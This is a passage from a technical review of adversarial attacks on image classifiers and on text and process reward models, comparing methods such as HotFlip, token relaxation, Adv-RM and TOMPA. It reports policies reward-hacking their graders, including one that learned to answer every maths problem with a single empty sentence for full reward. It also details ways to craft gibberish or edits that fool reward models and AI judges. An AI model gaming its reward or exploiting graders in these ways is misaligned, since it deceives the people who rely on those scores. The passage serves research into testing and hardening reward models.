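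Lower accuracy on original images may explain part of the decline. As the ℓ∞ limit rose from 4 to 16, that accuracy and the unforeseen-attack score both fell by about 11% of their starting values. Accuracy on original images can't explain the advantage of ℓ2 training, though, because the ℓ2 model was only 2.3 points more accurate on them than the model trained at an ℓ∞ limit of 16, but scored 13.2 points higher on unforeseen attacks.

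The size of the change to the image also affected the conclusion. One model trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist Elastic, an attack that bends the image, at small sizes but not at larger ones. Testing only at a small size would have wrongly suggested that robustness to ℓ2 changes carries over to bending. All the models trained against an attack still did better than the ordinary one on unforeseen attacks, so training against one attack gave some general protection.

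### People, paraphrases and gradients

A norm limit is poorly suited to text, and some testers don't use one. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a classifier that filtered a story generator's output. The classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury. It failed when it accepted a sentence that human labellers judged to introduce one.

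The team searched for failures in three ways. Contractors wrote examples by hand and could see the classifier's score as they wrote. GPT-3, a language model, then paraphrased the examples they had found, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. Finally, contractors rewrote injurious passages with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words with the largest gradients, where a change was likely to affect the score most, and offered replacements ranked by how much each one lowered the score. (The next section describes fully automatic attacks on words and tokens.)

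| Method | Training examples collected | Share labelled injurious | Minutes per failure, original classifier | Minutes per failure, final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 20 | 44 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | not reported | not reported |
| Rewriting with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 13 | 26 |

In separate tests, the tool cut the time needed to find each failure by 35% on the original classifier and by 41% on the final one, which the team had trained on examples from all three methods. The tool combined gradient highlighting with ranked replacements, and the experiment did not separate their effects, so the highlighting alone may have saved much less time.

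Paraphrasing produced the most examples, but labellers judged only about a fifth of them injurious, leaving roughly 2,600 confirmed failures. The tool produced about 3,000 and writing by hand produced about 700. These totals don't measure how efficient each method was, because the effort differed and the team updated the classifier during collection. Paraphrases are also less likely to reveal a new kind of failure, since each one starts from an example a person had already found.

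Training on the examples made failures harder to find with or without the tool. The remaining failures also seemed milder, though the evidence is weak. One researcher blindly rated ten tool-assisted examples per classifier and judged those against the more heavily trained classifiers somewhat less severe. The worst example for the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that a character's father had already died. Examples that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that most of its failures had been there from the start.

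The kind of failure found also depended on who used the tool. Contractors tended to find borderline or ambiguous injuries, especially against the more robust classifiers. When Ziegler and colleagues used the same tool, they found more direct and serious injuries, partly because they followed different strategies. The team also tried to train a language model to write adversarial examples, rewarding it when two classifiers disagreed. The model produced repetitive text, and the classifiers often disagreed over a harmless sentence that one of them had wrongly rejected.

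## Adapting the attacks to text and reward models

Every gradient attack described so far changes the input by small amounts, which is possible with pixels but not with words. Testing a reward model that scores images therefore requires hardly any new methods, but testing one that scores text requires attacks that use the gradient to choose between whole tokens. No simple limit on the size of an edit ensures that a text keeps its meaning, so a tester can raise a score without finding an error, because the edited text may deserve the higher score.

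### Reward models that score images

A reward model for images scores how well a picture matches a prompt, or how much people would like it. FGSM carries over if the tester adds ε times the sign of the gradient of the reward instead of the loss. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the tester replaces the penalty on the margin with

max( s − r(x + δ), −κ )

where s is the score to beat, such as the reward of a better image for the same prompt. Everything else stays the same, including the limits on pixel values.

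If the absolute values of the derivatives add up to 12, FGSM with a limit of 2/255 should raise the reward by about 0.09. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) studies models that rate a picture's quality without comparing it to an original, and finds that models with a smaller sum are more robust.

*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports an attack with the same limit of 2/255 on CLIP, a model that scores the similarity between an image and a text. The attack raised the average score of pure noise images from 0.203 to 0.304, above the score for the unattacked output of a good image-editing model. People would not mistake noise for a successful edit, so these high scores are clear errors. With a version of CLIP trained to reject unrealistic images, the average rose only from 0.091 to 0.096.

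Some of these gains are fragile. *FoCLIP* (2025) optimised images for a high CLIP score and then converted them to greyscale. Their scores fell by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original images.

CLIP was trained on pictures and captions, not human preferences. The closest test on a preference-trained model is in Kim and Sim's *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026). They define sharpness as the drop in reward after one gradient step of fixed ℓ2 length in the direction that lowers it. This is the ℓ2 single-step attack with its sign reversed. They then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score highly on the reward model HPSv2, and used two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, as proxies for human opinion. The sharper HPSv2 became around the generated images, the lower the other two scores were, with correlations of −0.80 and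 −0.67. However, all the measurements were taken over the course of training, so sharpness and the scores could correlate because both drift during training, without one causing the other.

Using the step as a remedy gives better evidence. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim perturbed each generated image with the step before computing the reward, so that the generator gained less from steep, isolated peaks in the reward. In an ablation, adding the step to one existing training method raised HPSv2 from 25.1 to 31.0, and the other two scores also rose. The human check had only 17 participants, which Kim and Sim say is too few for firm conclusions.

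Testers have also attacked general-purpose language models that accept images and grade them on request. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) adapts PGD, Auto-PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to raise the score that an AI reviewer gives a scientific paper. The gradient is harder to get when the judge writes its grade as text, because the written number has no derivative. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, avoid this problem by changing pixels to raise the probability that the judge answers "Yes" to simple questions about the image. They also move the judge's internal representation of the image towards those of high-scoring images. They report that the perturbations also work on judges that use other scoring procedures, including written grades.

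### Why the same step fails on text

A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The reward has a gradient with respect to these vectors, but only the vectors in the lookup table correspond to text.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the current token is at (0, 0). The vocabulary offers three replacements, at (0.6, 0.5), (−0.8, −1.0) and (1, 1), and the gradient of the reward is (0.5, −0.2). An ℓ2 step of length 0.1 along the gradient leads to (0.093, −0.037). No token is there, and the nearest is still the original, so rounding to the nearest token undoes the attack. The step must be longer than 0.82 before another token, the one at (0.6, 0.5), becomes the nearest. At that length, the new token is also 0.82 away from the end of the step, so its reward may be quite different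 from the reward at the end of the step.

The limit on the size of a change is just as hard to apply to text, as test cases that Tiwari and colleagues built for process reward models show. In one, they changed "3 miles" to "8 miles" and "5 times" to "7 times" in a question but kept the old solution, which was now wrong. In another, they reworded a step of algebra at much greater length without changing the mathematics. Measured by the number of changed tokens, the first edit is tiny and the second is large. Distance between embeddings is no better a measure, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors.

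*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that because text is discrete, language models are difficult to attack and their robustness is harder to define than that of image or speech models. To attack a reward model, the attacker also has to produce a pair of responses that the model ranks in the wrong order, not just one altered input.

### Gradient steps on embeddings

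The simplest adaptation drops the requirement that the result be text. In an embedding attack, the tester runs PGD on the embedding vectors as if they were pixels, letting them take any value within a limit.

To see how much this can overstate the danger, suppose that moving the embedding by (a, b) in the example changes the reward by

0.5a − 0.2b − 0.6ab²

which has the gradient (0.5, −0.2) at the start. The limit has to be about 1.41 to include all three replacements. Within that distance, the best embedding raises the reward by 0.72, while the best of the three tokens raises it by 0.28.

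An exact search over embeddings would give an upper limit on what any permitted replacement could achieve, since the search includes the embeddings of actual tokens. PGD is not exact and may miss the best embedding, so a failed attack does not prove that no harmful text exists. A successful attack does not prove that one exists either, because the embedding it finds may not correspond to any permitted token.

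Tiwari and colleagues found a wide gap of this kind in a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding one optimised vector to the end of several flawed solutions substantially raised their average reward. Adding one real token raised the average from 0.24 to 0.29 at best.

Embedding attacks are more useful in training, where speed matters and the perturbed input doesn't have to be readable. Tamber and colleagues add a random perturbation to every token's embedding, take one gradient step, project the result back into an ℓ2 ball, and train on both the original and perturbed versions. This is the random-start, single-step method described earlier, applied to embeddings instead of pixels.

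### HotFlip

Tamber and colleagues trace HotFlip to a 2018 attack on text classifiers by Ebrahimi and colleagues. It uses the gradient to rank real tokens instead of following the gradient to a new point. If g is the gradient of the reward at one position, replacing the token there with v should change the reward by approximately

g · (E_v − E_current)

where E is the embedding of a token. This is the linear approximation behind FGSM, applied only to changes that the vocabulary allows. It takes very little computation. For a response of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one forward and one backward pass give estimates for all 20 million single replacements.

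The table compares the estimates for the example with the true changes in reward.

| Difference in embedding | Estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.11 |
| (−0.8, −1.0) | −0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.20 | 0.28 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.30 | −0.30 |

The replacement with the highest estimate lowers the reward, because the approximation is reliable only for small changes and swapping a token is a large one. A tester therefore has to put each promising candidate into the text, run the reward model on the edited text, and keep the candidate with the highest actual score. Here, rescoring the two candidates with the highest estimates would find a gain of 0.11 but miss the largest gain, which comes from the candidate with the lowest estimate. A longer shortlist makes such misses less likely but requires more forward passes.

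Repeating the procedure gives a search over many edits. Tamber and colleagues keep 16 partly edited versions of a response at a time and generate 16 candidates from each. The reward model scores all 256, and the best 16 go on to the next step, where up to eight of the 16 can be versions kept from the previous step. Keeping several versions helps when two edits work well together but the first does little alone. The search can continue for 512 steps and score 131,072 candidates for one response, more than 13 times the number of passes AutoAttack uses on an image it cannot break. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller searches can make a model look more robust than it is, just as short runs of PGD did for image classifiers.

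### Optimising a distribution over tokens

A relaxation attack starts with a mixture of tokens at each position and gradually forces a choice. The tester gives every token v at position i a probability p_{i,v} and feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings. These probabilities can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient steps work. The result has to end as text, so the objective includes a penalty on entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

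maximise average reward − λ · H, where H = −Σ_i Σ_v p_{i,v} log p_{i,v}

A position split evenly between two tokens adds 0.69 to H, a 90/10 split adds 0.33, and a single token adds nothing.

Tiwari and colleagues used this method on process reward models, inserting 1, 50 or 100 tokens into flawed solutions to competition problems. They optimised one shared sequence on eight solutions from 2024 and tested it on eight from 2025. Each run took 1,000 steps of Adam. They drew the probabilities with Gumbel-Softmax, which keeps the result differentiable and adds random noise before the softmax so that the search tries different tokens.

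The weight λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.1 during the run. For 100 positions, each split evenly between two tokens, the penalty is about 0.007 at the starting weight and 6.9 at the final one. Rewards in these experiments lay between 0 and 1, so the penalty did little to stop the search from mixing tokens early on but forced it onto single tokens by the end.

Where the tokens go depends on how the model combines its scores for the steps of a solution. For the Skywork models, Tiwari and colleagues used the score of the last step, so they added the tokens at the end. For the Qwen models, they used the lowest score of any step. If the steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the solution scores 0.2, and no text added afterwards can raise it. They therefore inserted the tokens between the question and the solution, where they could affect every step's score.

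Optimizing over mixtures of tokens can still lead to a poor replacement. Suppose one position starts as an even mixture of the first two replacements in the HotFlip table. The averaged embedding is (−0.1, −0.25), which raises the reward by only 0.004. The gain increases as weight moves towards the first token, and peaks at 0.126 when that token has about 90% of the weight. The entropy penalty then moves the remaining 10% to the first token, and the attack ends with a gain of 0.11, although the second token would have given 0.28. Restarts from other mixtures can help, as they do for PGD.

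The tester should also convert the final tokens to text, convert that text back into tokens and score it again, because the new tokens sometimes divide the text differently, which can change the reward. Rounding pixel values before reporting an image attack is the same kind of precaution.

### The three families of attack on text

The distinction between single-step, minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks still applies, with edits in place of pixel changes.

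| Family | On images | On text | What the user of a reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | FGSM | One replacement chosen from one gradient | Whether errors turn up with almost no search |
| Minimum-norm | DDN, FMN | Fewest edits that make a rejected response outscore the chosen one | How easily a ranking can be reversed |
| Fixed-budget | PGD | Highest reward with k inserted tokens | How much undeserved reward is available |

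A single replacement without rescoring has the same weakness as FGSM, but it is fast enough to use in training. Tamber and colleagues make one HotFlip replacement in each training text and penalise the model if the edited version scores higher than the original. They test the trained models with the full search.

The minimum-norm version suits a developer who uses the reward model to choose between responses, because that choice depends only on which score is higher. The number of edits found is an upper bound on the minimum, as distances are for images, because a better search might need fewer. Tamber and colleagues record a failed search as 512 edits, which can dominate an average. If two searches succeed with 3 and 8 edits and a third fails, the mean is 174 and the median is 8. The relative size of the change also depends on the length of the response, since five edits leave most of a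 300-token response intact but 512 could replace every word.

In reinforcement learning, the language model can write any text, so it isn't naturally limited to a small number of edits. The fixed-budget version is more relevant there because it measures how far the reward can rise while the quality stays poor. The result is only a lower bound on what an optimiser could gain. The sequence in Tiwari and colleagues' test had to work on eight solutions at once, so a separate sequence for each solution would probably have raised the reward more.

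Comparing results at different values of k can also reveal a failed search. On two larger models, some of the optimised insertions gave a lower average reward than inserting nothing. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that one of these models resists the attack. That is possible, since the attack has to insert something and any insertion might lower the reward. But a few blank or neutral tokens would probably have lowered it less, so the search more likely got stuck.

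### When a higher score is an error

Tamber and colleagues argue that scoring models are easier to test than chatbots because a scoring model fails whenever it scores a worse text above a better one, while testers have to define each of the endless ways a chatbot can misbehave. The criterion is precise, but it depends on the edited text still being worse, and as the first section noted, an edit can correct the text.

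One remedy is to start from text known to be bad and allow only edits that are unlikely to repair it. Tiwari and colleagues started from solutions with flawed reasoning. The sequences they found on the smallest model were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which cannot correct an argument. This method doesn't require another judge, and it works well in mathematics, where someone can check the reasoning.

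The assumption is weaker for ordinary preference data. A rejected response may be good, only less good than the chosen one, so a few improvements could justify a reversal. The original label also becomes less informative as edits accumulate. A tester can reduce this problem by reporting only reversals that took few edits, or by reading a sample of the edited texts. Injecting unrelated sentences, which Tamber and colleagues also test, avoids this problem almost entirely, because a random encyclopedia sentence very rarely improves an answer.

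A second reward model can judge texts for which nobody has a label. Bukharin and colleagues build it into the search itself. They train a language model with reinforcement learning to write responses that maximise

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the model under attack, R₂ is the second model, and R₁ must exceed the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt. They try values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1.0 on R₁ and −0.5 on R₂ earns 6, while one that scores 2.0 and 1.5 earns −13. The search therefore avoids responses that both models like, even if they score very highly on the target. A gradient attack could use the same objective, provided the two models share a vocabulary.

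Strong disagreement between two reward models is a useful warning of poor quality, but mild disagreement is almost uninformative. In a simulation, Bukharin and colleagues let a large reward model define the true quality and trained two smaller ones on its preferences. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the responses from their attack, where the two models disagreed much more. If both models make the same mistake, they don't disagree, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Kim and Sim also rely on the models not sharing mistakes when they use PickScore and ImageReward to check HPSv2. A second model used in the search cannot confirm the result afterwards, because the search selected texts that that model scores poorly.

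An attack's success rate also depends on how strict the criterion is. If two responses are almost equally good, two reward models may rank them differently by chance. Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a stricter criterion for the simulation, under which an attack succeeds only if the attacked model scores the response above average when the response's true quality is at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. TextFooler, the synonym-replacement attack from the previous section, succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the looser criterion and on none under the stricter one.

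For real reward models, Bukharin and colleagues asked four people to compare 50 pairs of responses for each attack method, without knowing which attack had produced each response. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also judged the attacks, and a preference counted only if it held with the responses in either order. For Bukharin and colleagues' own attack on one reward model, people confirmed 83% of the errors, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed 24%. They warn that model judges may underestimate an attack's success because the same text can fool them too. Model judges can also overestimate it. For TextFooler's attacks on another reward model, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of the errors, while people confirmed about 20% and Llama 405B confirmed 2%.

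People are the most credible of the three judges for open-ended responses, but with 50 pairs the uncertainty is about five percentage points in either direction. They also can't judge candidates during a search that scores 131,072 of them for each response. It therefore makes sense to use known-bad starting texts or a second reward model during the search and have people check a sample of the results.

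## How the choice of attack shapes the failures found in reward models

Different attacks on images mostly identified the same inputs as vulnerable, but the results of two word-replacement attacks on text hardly agreed at all. Attacks on language reward models differ even more in what they may change. Some edit a bad response token by token, some add tokens to it, and some write a new response from scratch. A reward model can withstand one kind of attack and fail under another. The failures that matter most to its users are those that a language model would find and exploit during training.

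### Gradient swaps and plausible swaps

Tamber and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters and attacked it on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, after excluding every prompt on which any of the compared models already preferred a rejected response. Each prompt had one chosen and three rejected responses. They started a search from each of the 300 rejected responses and counted it as a success if the edited text scored higher than the chosen response.

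Three of the attacks use the same beam search of up to 512 steps and differ only in how they propose edits. The simplest inserts, deletes and swaps characters or words. HotFlip uses the gradient to propose token replacements, so it is the only one of the three that needs the reward model's weights. The third takes its replacements from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it, so they usually fit the context.

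The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the average number of steps in brackets. For sentence injection, any rise in the chosen response's score counts as a success, so its column is not comparable with the others.

| Adversarial training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
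| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| HotFlip, stronger | 30.3% (403) | 42.0% (382) | 89.7% (140) | 1.04% |
| One-step PGD on embeddings | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Sentence injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| All of these combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

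On the model without adversarial training, the language-model swaps succeeded more often than HotFlip and needed about half as many steps, even though HotFlip had access to the gradient. The gap widened after training against HotFlip, which cut HotFlip's success rate by 27 points but the language-model swaps' rate by only 2.3. At the stronger setting, the two rates fell by 53 and 10 points. A developer who tested only with HotFlip would therefore greatly overstate the gain in robustness.

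The success rates alone slightly understate how much the training helped. For the language-model swaps, they are close to their ceiling because a long search still fooled the model. But the model had become harder to fool, as the number of search steps rose from 49 to 76, and to 140 at the stronger setting.

Tamber and colleagues write in the text that their step averages count a failed search as 512 steps, but in a table caption they write that the averages cover only successful attacks. The first description is more likely, because the averages climb steeply wherever failures become common. If so, both attacks became harder after HotFlip training, HotFlip by much more, with successful HotFlip searches going from about 73 steps to 140 and successful language-model swaps from about 45 to 63.

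A more serious doubt is that some of the successes may not be errors, since fluent replacements can improve a response. In one of the published examples, the prompt asks for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs, and the rejected response complies. After 195 language-model swaps in its later steps, the response includes warnings that sharing such content is dangerous and that generating it is illegal. The reward model is still wrong to score it above the refusal, but part of the rise is deserved. HotFlip needed 371 swaps on the same response and produced mostly broken sentences. Tamber and colleagues note that many single swaps that raise a score may be valid in context. The 97.0% therefore probably includes some edits that improved the text, and the true gap between the two attacks may be smaller than the one in the table.

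### What else the comparison shows

Sentence injection finds a different weakness. Tamber and colleagues made 200 versions of each chosen response, half with a sentence inserted directly into the text and half with a language model blending it in. The reward model without adversarial training raised its score for only 2.33% of them, whereas a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a search query, did so for 31.2%. In one of the reward model's rare failures, the refusal to write the slur generator scored higher when it began with a line announcing that the model had been jailbroken.

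Training against injection almost eliminated these failures but left HotFlip's success rate at 92.0%. Training on perturbed embeddings had no consistent effect on injection. Injection's success rate was 1.99% at the medium strength shown in the table but about 4% at the weaker and stronger settings, which was worse than with no adversarial training.

The "PGD" training here takes only one gradient step on the embeddings, so its weak transfer to token attacks gives little evidence about how training with several steps would perform.

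In an appendix, Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever with simple edits, before and after training it against such edits. The results show how much a small search can overstate the strength of a defence.

| Search | Candidates scored, at most | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 beams, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 16 beams, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

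The large search shows that most of the weakness remains after training, although the small search's results suggest that training removed most of it. This test was not repeated on a reward model, but the method is not specific to retrievers. An even larger search would probably raise the lower figures in the first table too.

The choice of attack did not always change which model looked most robust. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of highly ranked reward models. The version with 3 billion parameters was the most robust under all three editing attacks. HotFlip, for example, succeeded on 68.3% of responses against it, compared with 86.3% for the 1-billion version and 88.0% for the 8-billion version. The largest model did slightly worse than the smallest under HotFlip, and the other two editing attacks reversed that order, but these gaps are about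 two points and could be due to chance. Under sentence injection, the smallest model was the most robust. Only large differences in robustness to edits seem to appear consistently across editing attacks.

### A process reward model that seemed to resist

Tiwari and colleagues report a sharper disagreement between two tests. The results come from their gradient search, described in the previous section, which inserts tokens to raise the average reward of eight flawed solutions.

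| Tokens inserted | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |

On Skywork-1.5B, the attack quadrupled the reward. The same 100 tokens also raised the reward of eight solutions to the next year's problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The gains were small on Skywork-7B. On Qwen-7B, every insertion lowered the reward, and Tiwari and colleagues conclude that this model resists the optimisation entirely.

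They then used each of two process reward models, Skywork-1.5B and Qwen-7B, to train a small language model with reinforcement learning. With Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, while the share of correct answers fell to 0%. The language model had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

One explanation is that the two tests allowed different changes. The token search could only add to the flawed solution, so the wrong step was always there for the reward model to detect. The language model could write any response, including one with no steps that could be wrong. Qwen's model is trained to locate the first error in a solution, so its score of 1.0 for a response with no errors is arguably correct. The mistake is to use the lowest step score as a reward for solving the problem, and inserting tokens into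 a flawed solution would not have revealed it, however good the search.

The other explanation is that the token search failed. As the previous section noted, a result below the score for inserting nothing suggests that the search got stuck. Measurements by Tiwari and colleagues also support this explanation. They compared the volume of the high-reward region around the tokens they found with the volume around random tokens. For a single token on Qwen-7B, both volumes were 1.420, so the search had apparently found nothing better than chance. With 100 tokens, the volume was 1.570 around the tokens they found and 0.421 around random ones, so the longer search did improve on random text, but the reward still ended below its starting point.

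Tiwari and colleagues blame the way Qwen's step scores combine. The lowest step score becomes the overall score, so raising one step's score may push another's below it. That may well happen, but it hampers this optimiser more than it protects the model. Only the lowest-scoring step supplies a gradient, so the search keeps losing its direction as different steps become the lowest. A search that rescored actual tokens would not depend on that gradient.

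Both explanations are probably true. Reinforcement learning found a failure that the token search could not have reached, but we can't infer from this whether tokens could also have raised the reward. For a single token, a tester can find out by trying the whole vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens and eight solutions, this takes 1.2 million forward passes, which is a lot but feasible. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did something similar for ordinary reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scoring every token in the vocabulary as a complete one-token response. An exhaustive search cannot get stuck, but it is infeasible for even two free positions, which would give 22.5 billion combinations per solution.

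The sample is also very small. Tiwari and colleagues optimised on eight solutions and list a single random seed. If one solution's reward falls from 1 to 0, the average falls by 0.125, so the drop from 0.658 to 0.355 could come from three solutions. Without an attack, Qwen's average was 0.658 on the first eight solutions and 0.287 on the second eight. Samples this different make it hard to conclude much from any row of the Qwen column.

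### What hand-made edits and training found in the same models

Before running any search, Tiwari and colleagues tested Skywork-7B and Qwen-7B with predefined edits, some of which kept the reasoning intact and some of which broke it. Rewording a solution or changing its length moved the average reward by at most 0.04 on either model. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the old solution no longer matched, lowered the average reward by 0.85 on Qwen and 0.45 on Skywork. Adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered it by 0.78 on Qwen and 0.15 on Skywork.

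By these measures Qwen is the better verifier, and the token search made it look like the more robust model too. Neither test gave any hint of the empty sentence. (Their results for a third edit, pairing a solution with an unrelated question, are hard to use. In the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch and Qwen largely misses it, but the summary table has an average drop of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.)

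For Skywork-1.5B, the gradient attack was a better guide to what reinforcement learning would exploit. Its tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words, which suggested that the model rewards the look of a mathematical argument, and reinforcement learning exploited a similar weakness. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 in training, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained language model's solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the language model before training. The wording alone accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

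The remaining 57% survived rewording, but the answers were still almost all wrong, so it does not reflect better reasoning. The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and faced very difficult problems, so its accuracy might have stayed near zero even with a perfect reward. Its low accuracy is good evidence that the high rewards were undeserved, but weak evidence that a better reward would have taught it mathematics.

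### Training a language model to attack

Several attacks on reward models do not use input gradients. One is Adv-RM, the trained attacker by Bukharin and colleagues described in the previous section. They compared it with TextFooler and with an ordinary language model trained on the target's reward. They trained that model for three times as long as it took to get the best results, to give it ample opportunity to hack the reward. The table shows how often human annotators confirmed that the target had ranked a pair wrongly.

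| Target | TextFooler | Over-trained language model | Adv-RM | A failure that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% | Gibberish in the middle of a long response |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% | No punctuation |

The failures in the last column have little in common. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer of attacks involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. An attack developed on one reward model would therefore have missed most of the failures in another.

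The disagreement signal affects which failures the attacker finds. In the simulation from the previous section, the full method succeeded on 92.9% of prompts under the strict criterion. When both reward models had equal weight, the rate fell to 16.4%. An attacker that only has to make the models disagree can write a good response that one model scores higher than the other does. When the target no longer had to score the response above average, the success rate fell to zero.

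The low rates for the over-trained language model are surprising, because it had optimised the same reward. Bukharin and colleagues report that its responses in the simulation were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A dedicated attacker thus finds much more extreme failures than ordinary training had reached by that point.

### Gibberish with a high score

TOMPA, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, drops the requirement that the text be readable. A language model writes an ordinary response, and a fixed mapping replaces each token with another. One version shuffles the vocabulary at random. Another decodes one model's token numbers with a different model's tokeniser, in which the same numbers stand for other words. The reward model scores the resulting text, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise that score. Because the mapping is fixed, the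 language model gradually learns which words turn into nonsense that scores highly.

Zhang and colleagues tested 800 responses to 100 prompts. Their main target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, the same model on which HotFlip succeeded in 88.0% of cases.

| Response | Average score | Outscored the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answer | 17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
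| TOMPA, another model's token numbers | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker repeated fragments in several languages and programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule". The reward model scored this output 43.75 and the GPT-5 story 30.63, which is clearly an error even without a panel of judges to confirm it.

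The reward model usually gives random tokens low scores. Before any training, the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 and beat the reference answer about 1% of the time. High-scoring patterns are rare, and finding them requires a search. On a second target, built on Qwen, the two versions succeeded on 97.9% and 92.9% of responses.

In one version of the attack, scores depended heavily on response length. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses made with another model's token numbers into shorter pieces and scored each piece. Up to 1,792 tokens, the average score stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to more than 30. A tester who capped responses at 1,500 tokens would have missed this failure. But the attacker had trained at the full length, and might have found other patterns at a shorter one.

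### Good responses with low scores

All the attacks described above look for text that a reward model overrates. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) also look for good text that reward models underrate. In their method, REFORM, a language model trained to give preferred responses proposes the most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the response so far with each proposed token added, and REFORM picks a token that lowers the score. To keep the text fluent, the selection rule also favours tokens to which the language model assigns high probability.

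Suppose three proposals lead to rewards of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, and the language model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02. Subtracting half the logarithm of the probability from each reward gives 1.55, 1.00 and 1.66, and the method takes the lowest. It therefore chooses the second token. The third has a lower reward but is too unlikely. (The published formula for this case adds the logarithm instead of subtracting it, which would favour unlikely tokens. This is presumably a slip.)

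To find overrated responses, Pathmanathan and Huang reverse both parts by training a language model on flipped preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses, and picking the tokens that raise the reward. In both cases, the quality of the response depends on the language model that proposes the tokens. They use Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the responses are still good or bad as intended.

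In a comparison of attack methods, random changes and a language model's edits to chosen attributes of a response could both find bad responses that the reward model overrated, but they mostly failed to find good responses that it underrated. REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide its search, found both kinds. A tester who searches without consulting the reward model may therefore miss most of the underrated good responses. These errors matter in training too, because a low score steers a language model away from a response that it should have kept.

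Pathmanathan and Huang then added failures to the training data, using variants of the 5% of preference pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy than the original when they padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but it did slightly worse with capital letters. In the ACL conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These four changes are milder than anything HotFlip or TOMPA produces, so the result does not show that the retrained model would withstand a more thorough search.

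The reported sizes of the training data are puzzling, because only variants that the reward model misranked were supposed to be added. Two variants for each selected pair could add at most 10% of the original dataset, and the reported sizes are larger by exactly that amount. Either virtually every variant fooled the reward model, or the figures describe the data before filtering.

### From attack results to reward hacking

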